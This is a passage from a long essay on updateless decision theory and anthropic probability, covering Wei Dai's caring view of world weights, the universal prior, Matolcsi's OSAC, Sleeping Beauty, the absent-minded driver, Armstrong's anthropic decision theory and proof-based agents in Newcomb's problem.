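so you should take the bet. Dai pointed out that this assumes you care about each universe in proportion to its measure. Someone who cared only about B would turn the bet down, and Dai saw nothing irrational in that. He thought you could care more about B even if its measure were zero.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that measure determines how likely you are to experience one outcome or the other, and isn't just a label attached to a universe. He compared Dai's bettor to a gambler in a single universe who bets on an outcome with a 10 per cent chance because he only cares what happens if it comes up. Finney said that this is rational in a certain sense, but that in practice the gambler will usually lose.

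Dai answered that evolution would eliminate such gamblers if there were only one universe, but that if both exist, the person who cares about B does well in B, just as Finney does well in A. Finney thought the symmetry broke down because we are more likely to find ourselves in A. He added that programmers who simulate two worlds can't make one likelier for its inhabitants by labeling it with a probability of 0.9, though running it nine times as often might work. Dai replied that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the extra runs, and he didn't see why they should care nine times as much about a world because it was run nine times as often.

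Dai proposed dropping objective measure. In his proposal, all possible universes exist, and the measure becomes part of the utility function, where it represents how much one cares about each universe. Members of the list were also arguing about Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed prior, which favours universes that are quick to compute. Under Dai's proposal, an agent that adopted the Speed prior should act as if large-scale quantum computers were impossible, but only because it cares less about universes that are slow to compute.

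### Four meanings for one number

A few months after setting out UDT, Dai returned to the question in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), which lists four interpretations he had held at one time or another, with his objections to each. The middle column here applies each interpretation to the two universes of 2001.

| Interpretation | What 0.9 for universe A means | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
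| Only one possible world is real | I am 90 per cent confident that A is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that picks the real one. |
| All possible worlds are real, and I am in one of them | I am 90 per cent confident that I am in A | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal. |
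| Some worlds are more real than others (the reality-measure view) | A is nine times as real as B | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about the process that makes them so. |
| All possible worlds are real, and I care about some more than others (the caring view) | I care nine times as much about A | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about, though perhaps values are allowed to be arbitrary. |

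Given the same 0.9, all four interpretations recommend the bet. A reader asked why anyone needs an interpretation, and Dai replied that each one suggests a different way to look for the right prior and a different approach to decision theory.

Possible worlds can all have equal weight only if there are finitely many of them, Dai argued in reply to a reader who thought unequal probabilities come from counting equal cases. The reader's example was a biased coin that lands heads two times in three, because two-thirds of the microscopic ways the toss could go end in heads. But if there is one possible world for every whole number, giving each the same weight above zero makes the total infinite, and giving each a weight of zero makes the total zero. Other readers suggested using calculus, since one can spread weight evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. But the spread is no longer even if you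 stretch that interval to cover the entire number line. Whether the weights are equal therefore depends on how you lay out the worlds, and you have to choose a layout.

Dai's main complaint about all four was that they are arbitrary. The prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet anyone who looked at a particular prior could learn something from it. One might answer that we are never totally ignorant, because evolution built useful expectations into our genes. Dai replied that we can trust those expectations only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating, which also has to start from a prior.

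Dai leaned toward the caring view because it is the most tolerant of arbitrariness. That is a weak reason to think the view is true. It moves an unexplained number into our values, where people already accept unexplained things, and Dai conceded that this may just add another hard problem about values. The view's fit with UDT is a better reason. A UDT agent uses world weights only to multiply utilities, and never has to decide which world it is in. A defender of the reality-measure view still has to explain why an agent should care about worlds in proportion to how real they are, which is what Dai had asked Finney.

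On the caring view, caring about a world is different from wanting something to happen in it. The weight on a world is how much its events count, while the utility function measures how good those events are. One reader objected that a man who cares about living until tomorrow doesn't give death a probability of zero, since he would then be happy to step in front of a bus. But the man's wish to survive belongs in his utility function, and he looks before he crosses because he also gives weight to the worlds where a bus is coming.

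### Short programs and Bigfoot

The best-known candidate for an objective prior is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to worlds that short programs can produce. Dai describes it as the result of feeding random bits to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its own language. A program's weight is the chance that the random input begins with that program, which is 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. A ten-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. A world's weight is the total weight of all the programs that output its history.

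This is a precise version of the idea that we should prefer simple explanations. The sun has risen every day so far. That fits both a law that it always rises and a law that it rises until next 1 June and then stops. A program for the second law has to include the date, so it is longer and gets less weight.

But the length of a program depends on the language. Dai asked where the information about which universal machine to use was supposed to come from. David Matolcsi illustrates the problem in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). He wants to be able to say that a friend who gives a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room is wrong. On some convoluted machine, however, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door right now" is a very short program, because the language has Bigfoot built in.

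Suppose adding Bigfoot to the laws of physics takes 100 extra bits on an ordinary machine. The program with Bigfoot has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the program without him, or about one part in 10³⁰. On the convoluted machine, adding Bigfoot might take only one extra bit, which would make the odds against him two to one.

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence comes in. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed translation program. If that program is c bits long, switching machines can't cut a world's weight by more than a factor of 2ᶜ, and enough evidence will overcome any fixed factor. Matolcsi answers that his evidence is limited and he has to decide now whether to go next door. What he has seen so far can't help him choose between the two programs, because both predict exactly the same observations until he opens the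 door. A UDT agent keeps its original weights on worlds that the evidence has excluded, so the choice of machine can matter to it even after the door is open.

### Why not care about the worlds where wishes come true?

If world weights are values, it is hard to see what is wrong with choosing weights that favor pleasant worlds. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post raised this problem, asking whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste. The commenter had no strong preference for the simplicity prior that science uses, under which the world may do horrible things to people, and asked why we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything works out the way you want.

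Dai, who appears to have written the replies, agreed that rationality doesn't determine the initial weights, and said they are a question for moral philosophy, as the utility function already is. But he denied that thinking something makes it so. He argued that you wouldn't adopt the wishful prior, because you also care about other worlds and want to make good decisions in them. He compared adopting it to changing your utility function so that everything has infinite utility, which nobody does either.

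This is a good answer to anyone who already has ordinary weights, because she must judge a switch to wishful weights by the weights she has now. The switch would lead her to stop locking her door and spend her savings on lottery tickets, which would turn out badly in most of the worlds she cares about, so she has no reason to make it.

The reader then asked why an agent should spend effort on worlds that are hard to improve when infinitely many go well by default. Neither of them gave the answer that UDT provides, which is that worlds that go well whatever the agent does cancel out of the weighted sum. An agent could put 99 per cent of its weight on those worlds and still choose as before, because only the other 1 per cent would affect its choices.

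Wishful weights therefore change an agent's behaviour only if they fall on worlds where odd behaviour is rewarded. The reader mentioned one such world, where your preferences are satisfied in proportion to how much of your skin is covered in red body paint. Dai asked whether the reader would put all their money into lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai asked, didn't the reader already care more about simple worlds?

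Some made-up figures show how much this test can reveal. Suppose a $1 ticket has one chance in ten million of winning $5 million, so on average it pays back 50 cents. Now give a weight of w to worlds that look just like ours except that any ticket you buy will win. If you value money dollar for dollar, you should buy the ticket when

5,000,000w + 0.5(1 − w) > 1

which is true for any w above about one in ten million. Somebody who turns the ticket down as a bad investment must give those worlds almost no weight. Plenty of people do buy the odd ticket, but very few put their savings into them, so Dai seems to be right that people don't have wishful priors.

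However, his test can't show whether people's weights measure caring, because someone who believes in one real world with a fair lottery also keeps her money. The reader called Dai's question a good point but moved back toward this ordinary view. Because wishing for things had never worked, the reader expected life to keep following the simplicity prior, which is "sort of like saying that only one particular simple world is real".

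Dai's reply also gives us no argument to offer the rare person who has wishful weights, since on the caring view she is making no mistake. Dai said that preferences aren't completely arbitrary, because moral philosophy contains arguments about what they should be, though he thought these were generally much weaker than the arguments about rationality. He also said that people, unlike ideal agents, have no well-defined preferences. This weakens his first reply, because someone whose weights are unsettled may have no firm basis for rejecting wishful ones.

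### Can any formal prior define probability?

Matolcsi would like a definition of probability under which his friend who fears Bigfoot is wrong. When he says there is a 10 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, he isn't talking about quantum randomness, since he has no idea how much that affects the weather. Past frequencies don't help with one-off questions, such as whether a particular war will end this year. Calling the number a subjective opinion makes it sound like a matter of taste, such as preferring vanilla ice cream. He considers defining the probability of an event as whatever the universal prior gives after updating on everything he has observed. No computer could calculate this, but he sets that problem aside because an ideal standard might still be useful. He still thinks the definition fails, partly because the prior depends on the choice of machine.

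Another objection is that the universal prior contains only worlds that a computer program can produce. Suppose aliens who had been honest about everything else said they had a device that can determine whether any program will eventually stop, which no program can do. The prior would still give their claim a probability of zero. Matolcsi sees no good reason to be so certain in advance.

The prior also has to account for Matolcsi's own observations, so the program must describe the laws of nature and then specify where in the universe to find him. A preference for simple laws thus becomes partly a preference for places that are easy to specify. His last post in the series mentions the strange result that a civilisation can gain weight at everyone else's expense by building the biggest obelisk, because this makes it easier to describe.

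Matolcsi also worries about simulations. We seem to live in the short period when our species will either spread to other planets or die out. Biological minds living through such a period use only a tiny fraction of a universe's usable energy, and an advanced civilisation could use far more to simulate such minds. Matolcsi argues that even a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation using a billionth of its resources this way would be enough for the simulated minds to far outweigh the real ones. Under the universal prior, you would then probably be in a simulation, and the probability you assign to rain would depend on who is running it and what they want you to do. Matolcsi credits Paul Christiano and others with discovering this problem.

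He thinks a different formalism may solve the problem of location, but the other three problems affect every formal prior he can think of. He also finds that defining probabilities by betting odds works for rain but fails for questions such as whether we are in a simulation. He concludes that probability is useful for everyday questions, as long as we assume an ordinary material world outside any simulation. For stranger questions, he asks only which action leads to a better world by his own values.

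One reader objected that this is an argument against particular formal systems, not against probability. We could equally conclude that we don't yet know the right prior. The objection seems fair, since Matolcsi has no proof that every formal prior must fail. But knowing that a good formula might exist doesn't help a designer who has to give a UDT agent its weights.

### Caring about dragons

If no formula gives the weights, they may have to come from values. According to Matolcsi, Scott Garrabrant cares about worlds in proportion to how simple their mathematical laws are, so he gets roughly the universal prior without having to claim that simple worlds are more real. A commenter under *On infinite ethics* similarly proposed caring about the total simplicity of good and bad experiences rather than their number.

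Matolcsi agrees that the weights are a matter of personal values, but he doesn't love mathematics enough to favor simple worlds. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post in his series, he suggests ranking worlds by how dramatic they are, with a weight of 1/2 for the most dramatic, 1/4 for the next, and so on. He finds this about as appealing as ranking them by simplicity. He also thinks it is cheating to care only about simple worlds from the start, because simplicity appeals to us only after we have seen how well physics works. If a voice from a burning bush offered you good evidence that the world is full of spirits and miracles, it would seem wrong to walk away because you had already picked your prior.

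He calls his alternative OSAC, for Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. The agent cares about many ways of distributing weight over worlds and moments, and gives each a share of its total concern. That share limits how much value the agent can get from the distribution. If a distribution has a 2 per cent share, the agent can't get more than 2 per cent of its total utility from it, even if it learns that the universe has a hundred times as many stars as it thought.

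Matolcsi guesses that simplicity gets only about 0.1 per cent of his concern. Almost all the rest goes to what he calls "mystical" distributions, such as those that favour dramatic or beautiful worlds. Yet he still behaves much like anyone else who believes in physics. In the most dramatic worlds there would be dragons, and he hasn't seen any. Someone who has seen no dragons can affect those worlds only by a roundabout route, for example if a drama-loving god created our orderly universe to find out who deserves power in a more exciting one. Matolcsi gives such routes the same 0.1 per cent that he gives to simplicity, then divides by four because the stories are far-fetched. This gives

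influence through simple worlds: 0.1%

influence through mystical worlds: 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%

so the mystical worlds supply 0.025/0.125, or 20 per cent, of his reasons for acting. He lowers this to 10 per cent because he seems to live at an unusually important time for the ordinary world, and then to 1 per cent because he has little idea what a god of drama would want from him. (He does think he should perhaps call his grandparents a bit more often.)

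This gives the caring view a better answer to the wishful prior than Dai had. You can care a great deal about worlds where wishes come true and still live normally. People in those worlds would see their wishes come true, so if yours never have, your choices have little effect there. In the comments, Matolcsi gave the example of a person who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them. She should arm herself only if she has met plenty of dragons. Updating on having seen no dragons means following one branch of that policy. The reader who had asked about this called it one big updateless policy.

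The argument doesn't cover worlds that look exactly like ours until tomorrow. People in a world where the sun is about to stop rising have seen everything we have seen, so our observations don't give us less influence there than in a world where it keeps rising. Only low initial weights can give us a reason to ignore worlds where it stops.

The calculation also depends heavily on Matolcsi's guess that the roundabout routes get the same 0.1 per cent as simplicity. The figure for simplicity hardly matters in itself, because it appears in both lines and cancels. But if he had given the roundabout routes 1 per cent, the mystical worlds would supply about 71 per cent of his reasons for acting instead of 20. When a reader asked why the two numbers should be related, Matolcsi answered that both depend on how odd it is to value mathematically simple physics, whether he or a god does the valuing.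 This is plausible, but it's hard to see how anyone would check it. He says he worries about making up weights until he gets the answer he wanted.

### Could we just add everything up?

Elias Schmied finds the caring view unmotivated because he thinks probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on what we want. He also dislikes an objective simplicity prior, partly because it depends on the choice of machine. His forum post *PSA* (2026), which lists Dai, Christiano and Garrabrant as supporters of the caring view, proposes doing without a measure. The probability of seeing something next would be the number of times it follows your present observations across all possible realities, divided by the total count of everything that could follow.

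Both counts are infinite, which makes them hard to compare. Schmied was inspired by Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which uses the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinite numbers of different sizes. In this system, infinity plus one is larger than infinity, so one infinite total can be larger than another. Ord's paper deals with much simpler cases than a sum over all possible realities, and Schmied presents his own idea as speculative and neglected.

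He hopes that simple worlds will turn up more often in the count, so that something like the universal prior emerges without being assumed. Commenters under *PSA* pointed to a known result of this kind, which gives equal weight to all programs exactly L bits long, for some large L. If a program needs only its first n bits to produce a world, the other L − n bits can be anything, so 2ᴸ⁻ⁿ of the 2ᴸ programs produce that world. Its share is 2⁻ⁿ, which is its weight under the universal prior. Simple worlds get more weight because their programs can be padded in more ways. Schmied acknowledged that he had probably undersold the universal prior. However, someone still has to choose the machine that runs the programs.

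Infinite sums can also depend on the order in which you add the terms. A commenter under Schmied's *A personal update on infinite ethics* (2026) gave the example of the values 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ... The running total goes 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, ..., so it is zero at every even step and grows without limit at the odd steps. The hyperreal sum is either zero or infinite, depending on a technical choice that amounts to whether the even or the odd steps count. Under either choice, putting an extra zero at the front of the list shifts everything along by one step and changes the answer from zero to infinite or back.

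Possible worlds have no natural order, so whoever adds them up has to choose an order. Schmied suggests that the only principled order may be the one a universal Turing machine provides, but then the choice of machine would again help determine the weights.

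## What becomes of anticipation when there are copies of you?

World weights apply to whole worlds, so they don't determine which person in a world you should expect to be. Normally this question doesn't come up, but suppose someone will copy you in your sleep, and one of you will wake in a red room and the other in a green one. You would probably want to know how likely you are to see red.

UDT doesn't say what to anticipate when there are copies of you, and a UDT agent can act without an answer. The agent is an algorithm, and it is still one algorithm however many bodies run it. A single world-program can describe the whole night by calling S twice, once with "red" as the input and once with "green", so its execution history contains both wakings. Both happen, so the agent has nothing to be unsure about. What happens to each copy affects the choice only through U. The designer has to decide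 how good it is for one copy to be comfortable and the other cold, but not which copy the agent is.

### Trading chocolate with a future self

In February 2011 the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that people could replace anticipation in a similar way. In *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* he considers someone who faces copying, merging or an amnesia drug and wonders whether to expect to "be" a particular future person. Armstrong suggests she ask how many chocolate bars that person would have to get for her to give up one bar now. If the answer is two, she values a bar for the future person half as much as a bar today. That exchange rate is part of her utility function, where Armstrong thinks anticipation belongs.

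The idea came to him when he imagined being one of two identical copies, one of whom was about to die. He would certainly give up a chocolate now so that the survivor could have two later, but he wouldn't do the same for a stranger.

You might give chocolate to a copy out of kindness, without expecting to be him, which complicates the measurement. Armstrong suggested a competitive game with chocolate as the prize, to bring out people's selfish side. This assumes that people already know which of their gifts to a copy are selfish, which is close to what they wanted to find out. Armstrong admits that his rephrasing shows where the problem lies but doesn't instantly solve it.

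### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually argue about these questions using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her wakings follow heads.

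In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi tries to settle the matter with bets. Each time Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. On heads she bets once and gains $2, and on tails she bets twice and loses $2 in total:

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $2 = $0

She breaks even, and an ordinary gambler breaks even at these odds when the probability of heads is 1/3. So money favours the thirders.

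Matolcsi then replaces the money with chocolate. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she is indifferent between the two offers.

If every chocolate counts in full, the first offer is worth half a chocolate on average. The second is worth p on heads and 2p on tails, an average of 1.5p, so she is indifferent at p = 1/3 again. But she might think that eating a chocolate, forgetting it and eating an identical one is no better than eating it once. Then she cares only about her chance of getting at least one. With the random numbers, that chance is p on heads and 1 − (1 − p)² on tails, so she is indifferent when

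½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is p = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the forgotten repeat is worth half as much as the first chocolate, the same method gives 3 − √7, or about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition falls somewhere in this range.

Beauty can also arrive at the halfers' answer. If the machine uses one random number for both wakings, and a second chocolate adds no value for her, her chance of getting a chocolate is p whichever way the coin landed, so she is indifferent at p = 1/2. All these calculations give the heads-world and the tails-world a weight of 1/2 each. The answers differ because Beauty's values and the setup of the bet differ.

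Armstrong built a whole theory on this kind of observation, first in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) and then in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of the fact that one exists as an observer.) At each waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Armstrong asks how much she should pay, and finds that it depends on how she feels about her other self:

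| What Beauty cares about | Expected gain if she buys at £x | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The total welfare of her copies, or some cause that all of them serve | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Only herself, if having the same body makes someone her | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Only herself, if having the same mind makes someone her | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

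(The last two rows come from a version with two possible Beauties, in which heads creates one of them at random and tails creates both.)

A thirder would pay up to £2/3, and a halfer who counts only one purchase would pay up to £1/2. But a halfer who reasons that her other self will buy too, and counts both purchases, would also pay up to £2/3, so the price doesn't show whether the buyer is a thirder or a halfer.

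Someone who cares about average welfare also has to decide whose welfare to include. If she averages over n other people as well as her copies, Armstrong's figures give a top price of £2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 50p with no other people, about 57p with one, and close to 67p with many. Halfers have long had trouble saying which group of observers they should regard themselves as a random member of, and here the same problem becomes a question of whom to care about.

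Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT. It takes the coin's probability of 1/2 as given, so it doesn't explain where that number comes from. It says that agents who aren't exact copies should connect their choices by looking for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their choices are related that comes true if they both hold it. If two similar agents both believe they will choose alike, they do. The belief that they will choose differently fails, as it did for the two copies in Dai's game. Armstrong notes that more than one belief can be self-confirming, even the causal decision theorist's assumption that the other agent decides independently, and that agents with different interests would also need an agreed way to divide the gains.

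### The absent-minded driver

The result of Beauty's coin toss doesn't depend on what she decides. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a harder case, which Dai discusses in *The absent-minded driver*. A driver's route has two exits. Leaving at the first pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. The exits look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so the best he can do is choose a probability p of continuing at any exit he reaches.

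Before setting off, he expects to earn

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

When he sees an exit, he may want to take into account the probability that it is the first one, which Dai writes as α. From the second exit onwards he can expect 4 − 3p, so his sum becomes

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so 3/5 of his arrivals at an exit are at the first. If he puts α = 3/5 into the sum and looks for the best p, he gets 1/3. But if he continues only a third of the time, 3/4 of his arrivals are at the first exit, so the new policy makes α = 3/5 wrong and also lowers his earnings.

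| Chance of continuing, p | Share of exits he sees that are the first, 1/(1 + p) | Expected payoff before setting off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

One of Dai's commenters tried letting α change with the policy by setting it to 1/(1 + p) in the sum. This gives a best p of about 0.53, which is still wrong because, as the commenter explained, the sum counts a trip that passes both exits twice, although it pays only once. Another commenter thought the driver should split each two-exit trip equally between the exits, which makes α equal to 1 − p/2 and the best p about 0.577. So even when the policy is fixed, people disagree about the probability, much as they do about Beauty's. A third commenter denied that any such probability exists, because on some trips the driver is at both exits.

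Dai's solution doesn't use α. The world-program gives S a random string at each exit, and S may exit on some strings and continue on others. Suppose each string is 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine equally weighted runs. If S exits only on 1, three runs end at the first exit with a payoff of 0, two end at the second with a payoff of 4, and four go past both with a payoff of 1. The average payoff is 12/9, or 4/3. If S exits on both 1 and 2, the average drops to 1. The policy changes what happens in the runs, but each run's weight stays at 1/9.

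A forum participant later asked whether the driver's problem could also arise for the weights in UDT. It can't in Dai's formula, where only the logical probabilities change with the policy.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry tried to keep the probability of being at the first exit by using a different rule for choosing on the road. Their rule accepts the best advance plan, but it can also accept worse ones. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. Always continuing is best, but the rule also accepts always exiting. A driver with that plan knows he is at the first exit, and if he continued just this once he would leave at the second and get nothing, so he has no reason to change. Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea still regard the conflict between the plan and the choice on the road as a serious problem. In one of their two solutions,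 the driver reasons about how absent-minded he is before he decides.

Other researchers rely more on the probability of being a copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since the predictor has already acted. But if it predicts by simulating you, you may be the simulation, in which case leaving the smaller prize causes the predictor to fill the box. They study how far this idea extends to other problems. An agent that reasons this way needs a probability of being the simulation, while a UDT agent does not.

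### Has UDT only moved the problem into ethics?

A commenter under Armstrong's post found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, because UDT "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". People naturally think their utility function is about their own futures, and they enjoy having a high chance of chocolate. UDT requires preferences about the whole universe, so you have to decide whether an extra copy of you with slightly worse chocolate makes the universe better, worse or neither. The commenter thought this combined probability and utility into one object that is easier to reason about but may be much harder to work out by introspection.

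Dai replied that he had never hidden this. He had already written in *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". The example in that post comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Physicists have two theories, T1 and T2, which are equally likely on the evidence, but T2 implies a trillion times as many observers. Before they can run a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother. He argues that we exist and should expect to exist in a universe with more observers, so T2 is almost certainly true.

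Dai turns this into a decision. The experiment costs a dollar, but if the physicists skip it and rely on T2 when T1 is true, a power plant blows up and kills someone. A UDT agent gives each theory a weight of 1/2 and doesn't update on its own existence, but the T2 worlds call its algorithm about a trillion times as often, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Dai compares this to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people to get a dust speck in the eye. An agent that adds up small benefits may skip the experiment, while one that refuses to trade a life for any number of dollars will run it.

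Some of Dai's readers used the connection to test their own beliefs. One pointed out that anyone who accepts the philosopher's reasoning and maximises utility must take a 50 per cent chance of killing someone to save a dollar. Another wanted to pay the dollar, because he cared only about whichever world was real, and concluded that he did not accept the philosopher's reasoning after all. A critic objected that UDT corrects some mistakes in the usual theories but leaves the actual questions to an unspecified "preference".

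The critic is right that somebody still has to supply the preference. But Beauty's coupons show that asking about preferences instead of probabilities can be useful, because people who argue about 1/2 and 1/3 may agree on the coin and disagree about whether to add or average. Dai wasn't sure whether to reason from probabilities to values or from values to probabilities. He had argued from ideas about simplicity to how much each individual should count, and from doubts about objective morality to the view that the choice of a prior may be arbitrary.

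### Would repeated experiments settle it?

The commenter who complained about the rug couldn't accept that such questions have no answer beyond our intuitions. If you went through many copying experiments, you would remember how often you had ended up as each copy, and these frequencies should stabilize over time, as they do with coin tosses. The commenter didn't know what the frequencies would be, or whether they would depend on something like the thickness of the silicon wafers in the computers running the copies.

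Dai answered with an experiment about cake. It starts with one person, A0, and each round goes as follows:

1. The experimenter makes two copies of A0, called B0 and C0.
2. All three guess whether they are A, without seeing their labels, and then learn the answer.
3. The experimenter copies each of them once more, and gives cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed correctly.
4. The experimenter deletes everyone except A0, who goes on to the next round.

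After ten rounds, the only survivor remembers being A in every one. But the copies eat twenty cakes in total if everyone always guesses "not A", and only ten if everyone always guesses "A". So how often the survivor remembers being A is a bad guide to betting.

The commenter called it cheating to change a frequency by killing observers. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills you the first time it lands heads. If you survive many tosses, you will remember only tails, but you were still right before each toss to give heads a probability of 1/2. In Dai's experiment, one in three of the people who learn their labels is A. The commenter got the same 1/3 by imagining that each person has a fixed amount of "reality fluid", which divides equally when someone copies them.

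This is a fair reply. If A has probability 1/3, "not A" is the better guess, so the commenter's way of counting favors the same guess as the cake does. Sleeping Beauty supports Dai's case better, because it doesn't involve killing anyone. Armstrong points out that a Beauty who always guesses tails is right at two-thirds of her wakings but in only half of the experiments. Repeating the experiment makes both frequencies more precise, but it doesn't settle which one she should use.

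Another participant argued that different copies will remember different frequencies, and that some will find secret messages in Morse code. The commenter replied that tossing a coin also splits observers, in a sense, yet we see ordinary frequencies instead of chaos. The answer was that versions of you who see chaos exist but have very little measure. The commenter thought this sounded like reality fluid under another name. Someone who holds the caring view could say that the chaotic versions matter less, but that doesn't explain why the coin in front of you behaves normally.

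A comment under Armstrong's *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, from the same month, calls anticipation a loose heuristic and treats probability as part of the standard for making good decisions. This view is harder to accept because people's wishes depend so much on what they expect to experience. Dai gave the example of someone who faces torture in an hour and wonders whether to make as many copies of himself as possible, all of whom the torturer will leave alone, so that he can expect to be one of them. The torture happens however many copies he makes, and the copies only add people to the history. UDT requires a utility for each version of the history, and his dread of the next hour doesn't determine one.

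Yudkowsky objected to switching to UDT because it doesn't tell him what he will see next. One forum member later suggested deriving an answer from UDT by making the probability of being each copy proportional to how much that copy values an extra dollar. Under this proposal, if a dollar is worth twice as much to copy A as to copy B, you should expect to be A with probability 2/3. Dai objected that a bet in some other currency would then give a different probability, and that it wasn't clear what you should expect when you aren't betting.

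In the same exchange, Dai said he would use UDT to make decisions and UDASSA to answer the general question of what to expect. UDASSA, which grew out of his ideas from the late 1990s, applies the universal prior to moments of experience, so a moment counts for more if a short program can pick it out. He was still confused about what to expect next given what he sees now, and about why his decisions under UDT don't use the expectations he gets from UDASSA.

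## When can the distribution be derived by proof?

World weights and attitudes toward copies are part of the utility function U, so a designer can supply them by deciding what she wants. She can't choose logical probabilities this way, because how a program runs doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. In simple problems, an agent can prove what follows from each of its possible outputs, so the mathematical intuition only has to return probabilities of one or zero.

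Vladimir Slepnev, the forum member called Cousin_it, described an agent of this kind in August 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program, world(), that takes no input and returns a utility. It calls another program, agent(), which returns a number standing for an action. The agent can read the source code of both, and nothing is random. It chooses as follows:

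1. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. It picks the statement with the highest U.
3. It returns the A in that statement.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2, which is closed, holds $1,000,000 unless agent() returns 2, meaning it takes both boxes. The world program calls agent() once to determine what goes in Box 2 and again to determine the payout.

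| agent() returns | Closed box holds | world() returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (take only the closed box) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 (take both) | $0 | $1,000 |

Each row has a short proof that uses nothing from the agent's code. To prove the top row, you assume that agent() returns 1, write 1 wherever world() calls it, and work out the result. The agent finds both theorems, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, and returns 1. In Dai's notation, P_1 gives probability one to the history that ends with $1,000,000, and P_2 gives probability one to the history that ends with $1,000.

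It is odd that this works. The agent never returns 2, so the theorem about taking both boxes has a false premise. In ordinary logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "agent() = 2 implies world() = $1 billion" is also true. If the agent could prove that, it would take both boxes.

One of Slepnev's readers explained why the agent can't prove two different payoffs for the same action. Suppose it could do so for taking both boxes. The world program returns only one value, so the agent could then prove that it doesn't take both boxes. From that it could prove any payoff for taking them, including $1 billion, and it would take them, even though it had just proved that it wouldn't. So the agent can't find both proofs if the proof system is consistent and the length limit leaves room for the extra steps.

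The agent can't use this argument itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent therefore can't rule out finding a better payoff later in the search, and it can't prove which action it will take before it acts. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss proof search and graphical models as two ways to reason about logically impossible suppositions.

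Another reader asked why the agent uses proofs when it could substitute each possible action into the world program and check the output. Slepnev agreed that proofs add little when the program calls agent() explicitly. They matter when the program contains code that behaves like the agent but has a different name.

### What if the world program hides the agent?

Nesov addressed that case in September 2010, in *Controlling Constant Programs*. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a program called agent2(), which always gives the same answer as agent() but may have very different code. An agent that only replaced the calls to agent() would treat the prediction as fixed and conclude that taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs give the same answer, and then derive the same payoffs as before.

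Nesov concluded that a problem statement shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the action. If the world program takes the action as a parameter, one can easily trace that parameter to the prize and overlook the prediction, which matters just as much. He recommends putting the agent's code back into the program, "forgetting about the seams", and leaving the agent to find every dependence. The program then has no inputs and a single fixed output. The agent can still control it in Nesov's sense, because the agent doesn't know the output in advance and the output follows partly from what agent() returns.

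Counterfactual mugging works the same way. If the agent can prove that Omega_Predict always matches its own answer, it can derive that the probabilities *a* and *b* are 1 and 0, so no one has to choose them. Proof can't supply the coin's two factors of 0.5, which are part of the goal.

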